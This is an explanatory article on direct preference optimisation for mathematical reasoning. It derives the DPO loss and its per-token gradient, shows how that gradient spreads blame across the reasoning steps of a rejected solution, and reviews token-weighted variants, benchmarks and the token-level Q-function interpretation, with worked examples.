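# Direct preference optimisation, credit for individual reasoning steps, and odds-ratio losses

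## What do preference losses compare, and what would it mean to credit a step?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one labelled better than the other, and training shifts the model towards the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to human judgements and then trains the language model to score highly on it. Their experiments covered the sentiment of generated text, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Other researchers then applied DPO to mathematics, where a response is a chain of steps and one bad step can ruin an otherwise sound solution. They disagree about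 whether comparing two complete solutions can teach a model which step was bad.

### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers call the model in training the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

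$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02. A long response can be very improbable even when each of its tokens is likely. A hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each have a total log-probability of −10.5, or about one chance in 38,000. The sum of token log-probabilities doesn't mark where one step of an argument ends and the next begins.

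Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual stage before preference training, raises this log-probability for a set of target responses. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the update for SFT and related methods with a coefficient on each token, which for SFT is always 1. Each token in a crucial line of algebra therefore gets the same weight as each token in "let us now consider". SFT also has no rejected responses, so the policy gets no examples of what to avoid.

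A preference pair consists of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt. In the original RLHF setting, human readers supplied the labels. In mathematics, the labels can come from an answer key, by sampling several solutions to a problem and pairing one that reaches the right answer with one that does not.

To turn such labels into a training signal, most methods borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to the other depends on the gap between their rewards:

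$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that response has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, an 88% chance. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property.

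### From a reward to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF. The policy should earn a high expected reward while staying close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

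The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

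This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

We can check this by writing the objective as one average, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, which equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

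Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.88 when $\beta = 0.5$, but only 0.73 when $\beta = 1$, because a larger $\beta$ penalises departures from the reference model more. For a real prompt, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write, and nobody can compute it.

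DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Put this into Bradley-Terry, where only the gap between two rewards counts. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the policy and the reference model can supply. Replace the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

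$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of a response, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$: take the response's log-probability under the policy, subtract its log-probability under the reference model, and multiply by $\beta$. When the policy starts out as a copy of the reference model, every implicit reward is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. In the toy case with $\beta = 0.5$, the implicit rewards at the optimum are 0.28 and −0.72, which differ by exactly 1, the true gap. (The odds-ratio losses that came later compare the same kind of pair without any reference model.)

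The reward in this derivation belongs to the complete response. The implicit reward is a sum of per-token terms, since log-probabilities add, but the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' totals. Suppose the rejected solution has an implicit reward of −2. The loss is the same whether all of the −2 comes from the one faulty line or is spread across every line. The distribution that training produces depends on the gradient and on how the policy generalises from thousands of other pairs.

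### What it would mean to credit a step

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem about how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. The paper's solution has three lines: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each. A model could also begin with 8 dozen, but then take a dozen to be ten, write 8 × 10 = 80 cookies, and finish with 80 ÷ 16 = 5.

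Each of those lines is a reasoning step, meaning one sentence or numbered line of a worked solution. Most of this research uses that unit, though it is rough, since a line can hold two inferences or none. The faulty solution can be given a single outcome label, which is based on the final answer and so marks the whole solution wrong, or a process label for each step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between outcome-based and process-based rewards in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, and note that process-based rewards can give more granular feedback. Process labels also take more work, because someone or something has to read every line. Outcome labels take less work but are sometimes wrong about the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the correct answer by a flawed route and so count as correct.

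The third line of the faulty solution is hard to classify even with process labels, because the division is right but the number going into it is wrong. Whether that makes it a bad step depends on what the labels are for. Credit assignment, the task of working out which tokens or steps caused a response to succeed or fail, needs a more precise criterion than "right" or "wrong".

Zhang (2026), in a survey of the subject called *From Reasoning to Agentic*, supplies a causal definition. Hold fixed everything before the step. Let the model finish the solution many times from the step it actually took, and many times from alternative steps, under the same rules for continuing and grading. The credit of the step is the difference in average reward:

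$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{prefix, actual step}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{prefix, alternative step}]$$

Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the policy solves Beth's problem 88% of the time from scratch and 90% of the time after writing "8 dozen". After "80 cookies" it recovers only 5% of the time, by noticing the slip, and after "80 ÷ 16 = 5" only 1% of the time. If the alternatives are the policy's own samples, the credits for the three lines are +0.02, −0.85 and −0.04. Nearly all the blame falls on the second line, and the first gets a little credit even though the solution failed. A perfect credit-assignment method would recover this pattern from the data, although a single outcome label contains none of it.

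Under this definition, a step's credit depends on the alternatives and on the policy that finishes the solution, so a step has no single credit independent of those choices. Zhang classes policy ratios, which include DPO's implicit reward, as proxies until someone checks them against interventions of this kind. A token whose implicit reward has dropped sharply may be the source of the error, or its reward may merely have dropped along with those of neighbouring tokens.

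Critics of DPO argue that one label per response cannot locate an error, an objection Zhang raises against outcome rewards in general. Defenders, including Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) in *From r to Q*, argue that the token probabilities of a DPO-trained model already encode credit.

How to credit individual steps probably matters more for longer solutions. In reinforcement learning, some popular methods give every token in a response the same credit, which Zhang calls "a crude approximation" but one that works for shorter trajectories. A grade-school problem takes about 500 tokens, while hard competition problems can take 30,000 or more.

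### The benchmarks, and how to read a small gain

Beth's problem comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had people write. The test split has 1,319 of them. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic. When the same team fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer without any working, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

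*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with 5,000 set aside for testing. The problems span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. In one, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble plus three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different pairs he can pick. The answer is seven, because he can pick two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours. The models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Some papers, including *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), use MATH-500, a 500-problem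 subset of the test split, to save money.

MMLU tests knowledge across 57 subjects with four-option questions. Its STEM part covers physics, computer science, mathematics and other sciences. A sample question from high-school mathematics asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76; subtracting 25 from 100 without adding one gives 75. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the test, reported that GPT-3 scored 36.7% on the STEM part, where guessing would score 25%. A model can pick a letter without writing any steps, so MMLU gives the least direct evidence of the three about step-level learning.

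None of them is very direct, though. All three grade the final answer, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this can give full marks to wrong reasoning. Benchmark accuracy is itself an outcome label, so a training method that raises it may have taught the model to avoid bad steps, or may have improved something else, such as its consistency.

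By 2026 the best models score near the maximum on these tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 92.6% on GSM8K, 64.5% on MATH and 90.1% on the whole of MMLU for its larger base model, before any fine-tuning or preference training. Finished models do better. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists strong models at about 96 to 98% on GSM8K and up to 94.5% on MMLU, and OpenAI's o1 was already almost perfect on MATH in December 2024, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). Small models now score highly too. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports 90.0% on MATH-500 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. To tell the best models apart, researchers now use harder sets; *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), for instance, includes problems from the 2026 AIME, an American olympiad qualifier.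 Scores from the DPO papers of 2024 are therefore useful for comparing training methods on the same model, but of little use for judging what language models can do today.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5% of GSM8K's questions contain errors, so a perfect score would be slightly suspicious. One problem, for example, mentions ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. A cleaned-up version, GSM8K-Platinum, keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 test problems, according to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026).

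Chance matters more than bad questions when two methods finish close together. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that gets 60% on GSM8K, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 1319} \approx 0.013$, or 1.3 percentage points. If two such models are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 1.9 points, so a reported gain of one point could easily be due to chance. The true figure is usually somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. The formula also leaves out the variation between training runs, which can only be measured by training the model more than once.

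## When one step is wrong, which tokens does the DPO loss push down?

The policy learns about a single step only through the gradient of the DPO loss, which measures how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient for one preference pair takes only a few lines to derive, and we can use it to work out how much of the downward push on a wrong solution falls on the wrong step.

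### One coefficient for every token

Write $m$ for the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, and $1-\sigma(m)$ is the same thing as $\sigma(-m)$. Therefore

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = -\frac{\sigma'(m)}{\sigma(m)} = -\sigma(-m)$$

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the gradient from the same two identities. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities have a gradient, and each of them is a sum over tokens:

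$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

The coefficient $\beta\sigma(-m)$ multiplies every term in the brackets, so the loss pushes every token of the chosen response up and every token of the rejected response down with the same coefficient. The formula doesn't distinguish tokens in a sound step from tokens in a faulty one.

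With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the coefficient starts at 0.05 for every chosen token and −0.05 for every rejected one, because the margin is zero at the start of training and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Its magnitude shrinks to about 0.012 if the margin grows to 2, and rises to 0.088 if the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order with a margin of −2.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likens the sigmoid factor to an adaptive learning rate, "shared across all tokens" in both responses. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this factor, the language model could degenerate. The factor sets how strongly each pair updates the policy compared with other pairs, but it doesn't affect how that update is distributed among the tokens within a pair.

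### A quarter of the push, or half

*Reasoning Paths Optimization* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates reasoning errors with this problem. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. How many does he have now? The steps in a correct solution are that Roger started with 5 balls, two cans hold 6, 5 + 6 = 11, and the answer is 11. One of the wrong solutions is correct up to the 6, but then has 5 + 6 = 13 and the answer 13.

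Suppose the wrong solution has 40 tokens: 20 for the two correct opening lines, 10 for the faulty addition and 10 for the final answer. Suppose also that the correct solution in the pair starts with a different word, so the two share no opening text. Each of the 40 tokens gets a coefficient of −0.05, for a total of −2.0. The faulty addition accounts for a quarter of that total (−0.5), and the two correct lines account for half (−1.0).

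To explain why preference training sometimes does little for reasoning, or even harms it, Chia and colleagues hypothesised in 2024 that such methods "may indiscriminately target the entire reasoning path" when the error is in one place. The coefficients support this hypothesis for a pair of responses that have nothing in common at the start.

The result changes if the two solutions begin with the same tokens. Let $t_0$ be the first position where they differ. Each token before $t_0$ follows the same prefix in both responses, so its log-probability is the same function of the parameters in both sums, and the subtraction removes it. This cancellation is exact for any model at any point in training, and the shared tokens' terms drop out of both the margin and the gradient.

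If the first 20 tokens of the wrong solution match the chosen one, the total shrinks from −2.0 to −1.0. Half of that falls on the faulty addition and half on the answer line after it. The second half is still somewhat misdirected, because the answer line only copies the 13 and, like the last line of Beth's faulty solution, should get very little of the blame.

A closer match does better still. If the two solutions are word-for-word the same up to "5 + 6 =", the first token to receive any push is the wrong number itself. DPO then points straight at the error with only one label for the pair, because whoever built the pair had already located the error. (Step-DPO, a later method, constructs its pairs this way on purpose.)

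Two solutions sampled separately will seldom match for that long. Another wrong solution that Chia and colleagues show begins "Roger has 5 balls at first", while the correct one uses "started with". Both openings are true, but they differ at the second word. Every prefix after that is different, so no later token is certain to cancel. If the rejected solution later includes a correct line stating that two cans of 3 make 6, each token of that line still has a coefficient of −0.05. The pair also trains the policy to favour "started with" over "has", which nobody intended.

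### Dilution in near-identical pairs

*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this cancellation, though in a setting outside mathematics. It trains models to extract structured records from clinical messages and scientific text. The models write JSON, a data format full of brackets, quotation marks and repeated field names. The chosen and rejected records are almost the same, differing for instance in one label.

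Fodeh and colleagues derive the one-pair gradient token by token and find the same two regimes. The terms cancel exactly before the first token where the completions differ, but are not guaranteed to cancel after it. Once a label has changed, even an identical closing bracket follows a different prefix, so its terms may not cancel. They call the result gradient dilution because few tokens decide whether a record is correct. On average, those tokens make up about 20.0% of a completion in the clinical data and 13.4% in the scientific data. The second figure is roughly half the share in the 40-token tennis-ball example.

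They also notice a drawback of the cancellation. If the policy is unsure of a correct token in the shared opening, DPO gives that token no direct support, because the chosen response pushes it up and the rejected response pushes it down by the same amount. In the tennis-ball problem, a policy that only occasionally gets as far as "two cans of 3 is 6" would get no direct help with that line from a pair that shares it, because such a pair directly trains only the addition and whatever follows.

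### Near-certain tokens barely move

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* that this same gradient can move some tokens much more than others. $\beta$ scales every token's log-probability gradient equally, but that gradient can be large for one token and tiny for another.

Much of the difference comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. If the token that actually appears has probability $p$ and logit $z$, then

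$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \ \text{ for every other token } v$$

For a token with probability $p = 0.99$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is only 0.01. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) sum the absolute values of the derivatives with respect to all the logits and get $2(1-p)$, so a token the policy predicts confidently contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

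The table below applies this to four tokens of the wrong tennis-ball solution, using invented probabilities and assuming that the two solutions share no opening. The last column is the coefficient, −0.05, multiplied by $1-p$.

| Token in the rejected solution | Probability | Push on its own logit |
|---|---|---|
| "started", after "Roger" (harmless wording) | 0.40 | −0.0300 |
| "6", for the two cans (correct arithmetic) | 0.97 | −0.0015 |
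| "13", after "5 + 6 =" (the error) | 0.05 | −0.0475 |
| "13", in the answer line (a copy of the error) | 0.98 | −0.0010 |

The error receives a quarter of the push on these four tokens when measured by coefficient, but 59% when measured at the logits. At the logits, the loss barely pushes down the correct arithmetic and the copied answer, which partly corrects the misdirection. It still pushes down the harmless choice of "started", because the policy could easily have written something else there.

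So the softmax shifts the push towards uncertain tokens, which are not necessarily wrong. An arithmetic slip is often a low-probability token, but the choice between "Roger" and "He" is uncertain too. And if the policy consistently makes the same mistake and writes 13 with probability 0.95, the push on that logit is only −0.0025, less than a tenth of the push on the choice of wording.

There is one place where this doesn't apply, and it is the first point of difference between two solutions that share an opening. The two competing tokens there follow the same prefix and so come from the same softmax, and the gap between their log-probabilities equals the gap between their logits:

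$$\log p_{11} - \log p_{13} = z_{11} - z_{13}$$

The factors of $1-p$ drop out, so the logit of 11 gets a push of +0.05 and the logit of 13 gets −0.05, however confident the policy was in either token. The other logits get no push. Sharing the same text right up to the error therefore removes the penalty on the sound steps, and it also pushes the error down at full strength even when the policy was sure of it.

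Away from that point, pushing one token down also raises the logits of the others, in proportion to their current probabilities. If 11 had probability 0.90 when the policy wrongly wrote 13, the logit of 11 rises by 0.045. If the most probable alternative had been 12, most of the increase would have gone to 12.

In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the gradient for individual tokens with respect to the whole network. The softmax formula gives only part of this gradient. They worked mainly with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over length. Most tokens had very small gradients and a few had very large ones. Gradient size had a strong negative correlation with the token's probability in both chosen and rejected responses. They report the same pattern for DPO.

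Their opening example is structured like Roger's. The prompt asks for 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order, and then for the first number. The rejected response lists them in the wrong order and answers 1. The tokens with below-average probability include that final 1 and the first digit of the misplaced 22, but not the second digit, which is likely to follow the first 2.

Yoon and colleagues then trained only on tokens below the average probability of their response, fewer than half of the total. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers to general instructions, this raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 18.1% to 23.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model and from 25.4% to 29.4% with an 8-billion one. In the SimPO experiments, training on only the high-probability tokens brought no gain, and training on the same number of randomly chosen tokens did worse than training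 on all of them. The low-probability tokens seem to carry most of the useful signal in chat data. None of these experiments measured whether the selected tokens were the mistaken ones, and in a mathematical solution many of them would probably be matters of phrasing.

### Shared parameters

Everything so far concerns the direct push on a token. What happens to its probability after an update also depends on all the other tokens in the pair, since they share one set of parameters. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $k$. After a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, that log-probability changes by approximately

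$$\Delta_k \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{chosen}} g_k\cdot g_t \;-\; \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{rejected}} g_k\cdot g_t\Big]$$

For a rejected token, the second sum includes $g_k\cdot g_k$, which is never negative, so the token's own term can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. The other terms can have either sign. Suppose both solutions say that two cans of 3 make 6, after differently worded openings. The two copies of that line probably have similar gradients, so the upward push on one largely offsets the downward push on the other, and might even leave the rejected copy more likely than before. Full cancellation is guaranteed only for a prefix that is identical in both solutions. For other tokens, the degree of cancellation has to be measured.

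Saini and colleagues also studied chat data. In a standard set of human preferences over assistant replies, 69 kinds of token, under one common tokenizer, make up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens that the two replies in a pair share. Such frequent tokens are mainly words like "the" and "is", punctuation and formatting marks. The team compared the gradient directions of the chosen and rejected replies at several points in DPO training. The two directions were less alike every time when they left the frequent tokens out of both. Common words therefore account for part of the overlap between the two gradients, where the upward and downward pushes oppose each other. This is somewhat reassuring about reworded steps, although function words are very different from lines of arithmetic.

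Chosen tokens are subject to the same cross-effects, so a token with an upward coefficient may not become more likely. Fodeh and colleagues call this failure preferred-token erosion. The margin depends on the total change across both solutions, so it can grow even when a correct token becomes less likely. Suppose the log-probability of "11" falls by 0.3, those of the other chosen tokens don't change, and the rejected solution's total log-probability falls by 2. The reference-adjusted gap still widens by 1.7, so the loss goes down.

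Their remedy, TAB-PO, keeps the DPO loss and adds an SFT term on chosen tokens whose probability is below a threshold, set at 0.87 in their reference runs. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the scientific data, the F1 score for relations between terms (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 50.6 after SFT, 51.1 after DPO and 56.6 after TAB-PO. This large gain is weak evidence about dilution, because the added term doesn't change the equal coefficients in the DPO part and may help simply by giving the policy more supervised training on difficult tokens. Fodeh and colleagues also addressed dilution directly by giving the decisive tokens extra weight. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the relation score only from 46.7 to 47.1, but they tested it on top of TAB-PO, which may already have fixed most of the problem.

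### Does sparing the correct tokens help?

If penalising correct tokens does real damage, a method that spares them should do better. Such a method can weight each token's term in the gradient, as *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) does for both responses. The difficulty is finding the weights without marking the errors by hand.

Dutulescu and colleagues take their weights from the dot products in the formula above. For each rejected token, they compute how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of the chosen response, and with the average gradient over all chosen responses in the data. If either alignment is strong, pushing the token down would work against what the policy is supposed to learn, so the token gets a smaller weight. They compute the weights once, before training starts, and don't reweight the chosen tokens. Their formula only allows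 weights between 0.27 and 0.73, whereas standard DPO gives every token a weight of 1.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 general preference pairs and averaged three runs. On MATH, the SFT model scored 67.7%, standard DPO 68.7% and the weighted version, GAW-PO, 70.4%. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.4 points, so the gain over DPO is probably real, though small. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse than GAW-PO, so a weaker penalty alone does not explain the whole gain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.8%, below both DPO (33.3%) and the SFT model.

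In a sweep over $\beta$, standard DPO had its best average over 11 benchmarks at about $\beta = 0.02$ and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO did best. The gradient may explain DPO's drop. With $\beta = 0.002$, the chosen response has to gain 1,000 units of log-probability on the rejected one before the margin reaches 2, so the sigmoid factor stays near 0.5 and the updates barely weaken. Small errors in which tokens are penalised can then accumulate for a long time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same margin takes a gain of only 20, so the updates weaken before most of the damage occurs.

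DPO gives every token in a response the same coefficient, which Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) call "uniform summation" in *Se-DPO*. They tracked the implicit reward of individual tokens through an ordinary DPO run and found that it changed by very different amounts from token to token, despite the equal coefficients. Most of the tokens with the largest values early on were not among those with the largest values at the end, and the pattern took most of the run to settle.

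The method multiplies each token's implicit reward by a credit that changes during training. A small network calculates each credit from the current size of the implicit reward and how uncertain the reference model was at that position. The credits in a response average 1. In a separate check, 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early in training were also in the top fifth at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance.

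With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Se-DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%, while a version with fixed credits reached 41.2%. On MT-Bench, another chat test, the score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Zhao and colleagues did not test mathematics. Their credit depends on how far a token's probability has moved, regardless of direction, so a large value does not indicate a mistake. They cite earlier work that found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks, and they attribute this finding to measuring too early in training.

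### One pair and many

For a single pair, the coefficients and the cancellation of an identical opening follow from the algebra. Which probabilities fall also depends on the dot products, which differ between networks.

Training adds up the updates from thousands of pairs, and a correct line in one pair's rejected solution may also appear in another pair's chosen solution. "Two cans of 3 is 6" belongs to many good solutions of Roger's problem, whereas 5 + 6 = 13 will rarely lead to the right answer. Rafailov and colleagues claim in *From r to Q* that DPO can do some credit assignment. This is compatible with the equal coefficients within each pair, provided the pushes on correct lines average out across the data.

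## Can labels on whole responses still teach a model which step was wrong?

Labels on many pairs together contain information about individual steps that one label lacks. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues prove that a policy that fits whole-response preferences perfectly also gives each token a credit with a definite mathematical meaning. Researchers disagree about how close real training comes to that policy.

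### A value for every token

The original derivation of DPO treats a complete response as a single choice. Rafailov and colleagues instead describe generation as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. Each token may earn a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, which can be zero for every token except the last. The Bradley-Terry model then compares the total rewards of the two responses.

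The aim is still to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model. Write $V^*(s)$ for the value of a state, meaning the best result any policy can expect from there on after subtracting the KL penalty. At the end of a response the value is zero. Before that, it follows the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}), \qquad V^*(s_t) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta}$$

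$Q^*$ scores a token by its immediate reward, its probability under the reference model and the value of the text it leads to. The second formula combines the scores of all possible tokens into one value, using a smooth ("soft") maximum. Text only gets longer, so we can solve both formulas by working backwards from the end.

The optimal policy chooses each token with probability $e^{(Q^*-V^*)/\beta}$, which is a softmax over the Q-values. A language model also produces its probabilities with a softmax, so its logits can serve as Q-values. Hence the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function*. Taking logarithms and substituting the first formula gives the main result:

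$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The left side is the token's implicit reward. The right side is its optimal advantage, which is its immediate reward plus the change it makes to the text's value. A correct line of algebra has no immediate reward, but its implicit reward is positive if it makes a correct answer more likely.

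If we add this up over a response, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$. This last term equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the original derivation and likewise cancels between the two responses. The token-level argument therefore leads to the ordinary DPO loss, without any labels on steps.

Rafailov and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this to every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model. Whatever the token rewards are, some policy has log-ratios that produce the same preferences. But different token rewards can produce identical preferences. Suppose $\Phi$ is any function of the text so far that is zero at the end. Adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward of every token changes the total reward of both responses by the same constant, so the preferences stay the same. This change, called reward shaping, doesn't alter the optimal policy either.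 We therefore can't tell from whole-response labels which of these reward functions is the true one, but they all have the same optimal log-ratios and so give the same credits.

None of this guarantees that training gives each step the right credit. Rafailov and colleagues also show that every language model, including a badly trained one, is the optimal Q-function for some reward. They write that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one. Zhang interprets the result more boldly and suggests that credit assignment may be a "free" by-product of preference training.

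### Two steps, four solutions

Suppose a problem takes two steps, and the reference model picks the right or the wrong option with probability 0.5 at each. The reward is 1 if both steps are right and 0 otherwise, and $\beta = 1$. After a wrong start no reward is possible, so the value is 0. The other two values are

$$V^*(\text{right start}) = \log(0.5\,e^{1} + 0.5) = 0.620, \qquad V^*(\text{prompt}) = \log(0.5\,e^{0.620} + 0.5) = 0.357$$

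The credits are the changes in value, plus the reward of 1 when the second step completes a correct solution.

| Choice | Credit | Probability under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at step one | +0.263 | 0.65 |
| Wrong at step one | −0.357 | 0.35 |
| Right at step two, after a right start | +0.380 | 0.73 |
| Wrong at step two, after a right start | −0.620 | 0.27 |
| Either option at step two, after a wrong start | 0 | 0.50 |

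All three failed solutions have the same total, −0.357, but it splits differently depending on which step is wrong. If only the second step is wrong, the first step gets +0.263 and the second gets −0.620. If the first step is wrong, it gets the whole −0.357 and the second step gets zero. Zhang's definition of credit, applied to the reference model's average rewards, gives values with the same signs and similar sizes. A right first step gets +0.25 and a wrong one gets −0.25. After a right first step, a right second step gets +0.5 and a wrong one gets −0.5.

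The labels only compare complete solutions, but the probability of a start is the sum of the probabilities of the solutions that begin with it. Under Bradley-Terry, the correct solution beats each of the others 73% of the time. The policy that fits these preferences gives the correct solution a probability of 0.475 and each failed solution 0.175. A right start leads to the correct solution or to one failed solution, so its probability is 0.475 + 0.175 = 0.65, up from 0.5 under the reference model. The other credits follow in the same way.

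We can also check the point about reward shaping here. If we give a reward of 0.3 for a right start, then 0.7 for a right second step and −0.3 for a wrong one, the four solutions' totals and every credit in the table stay the same.

### What the training data have to supply

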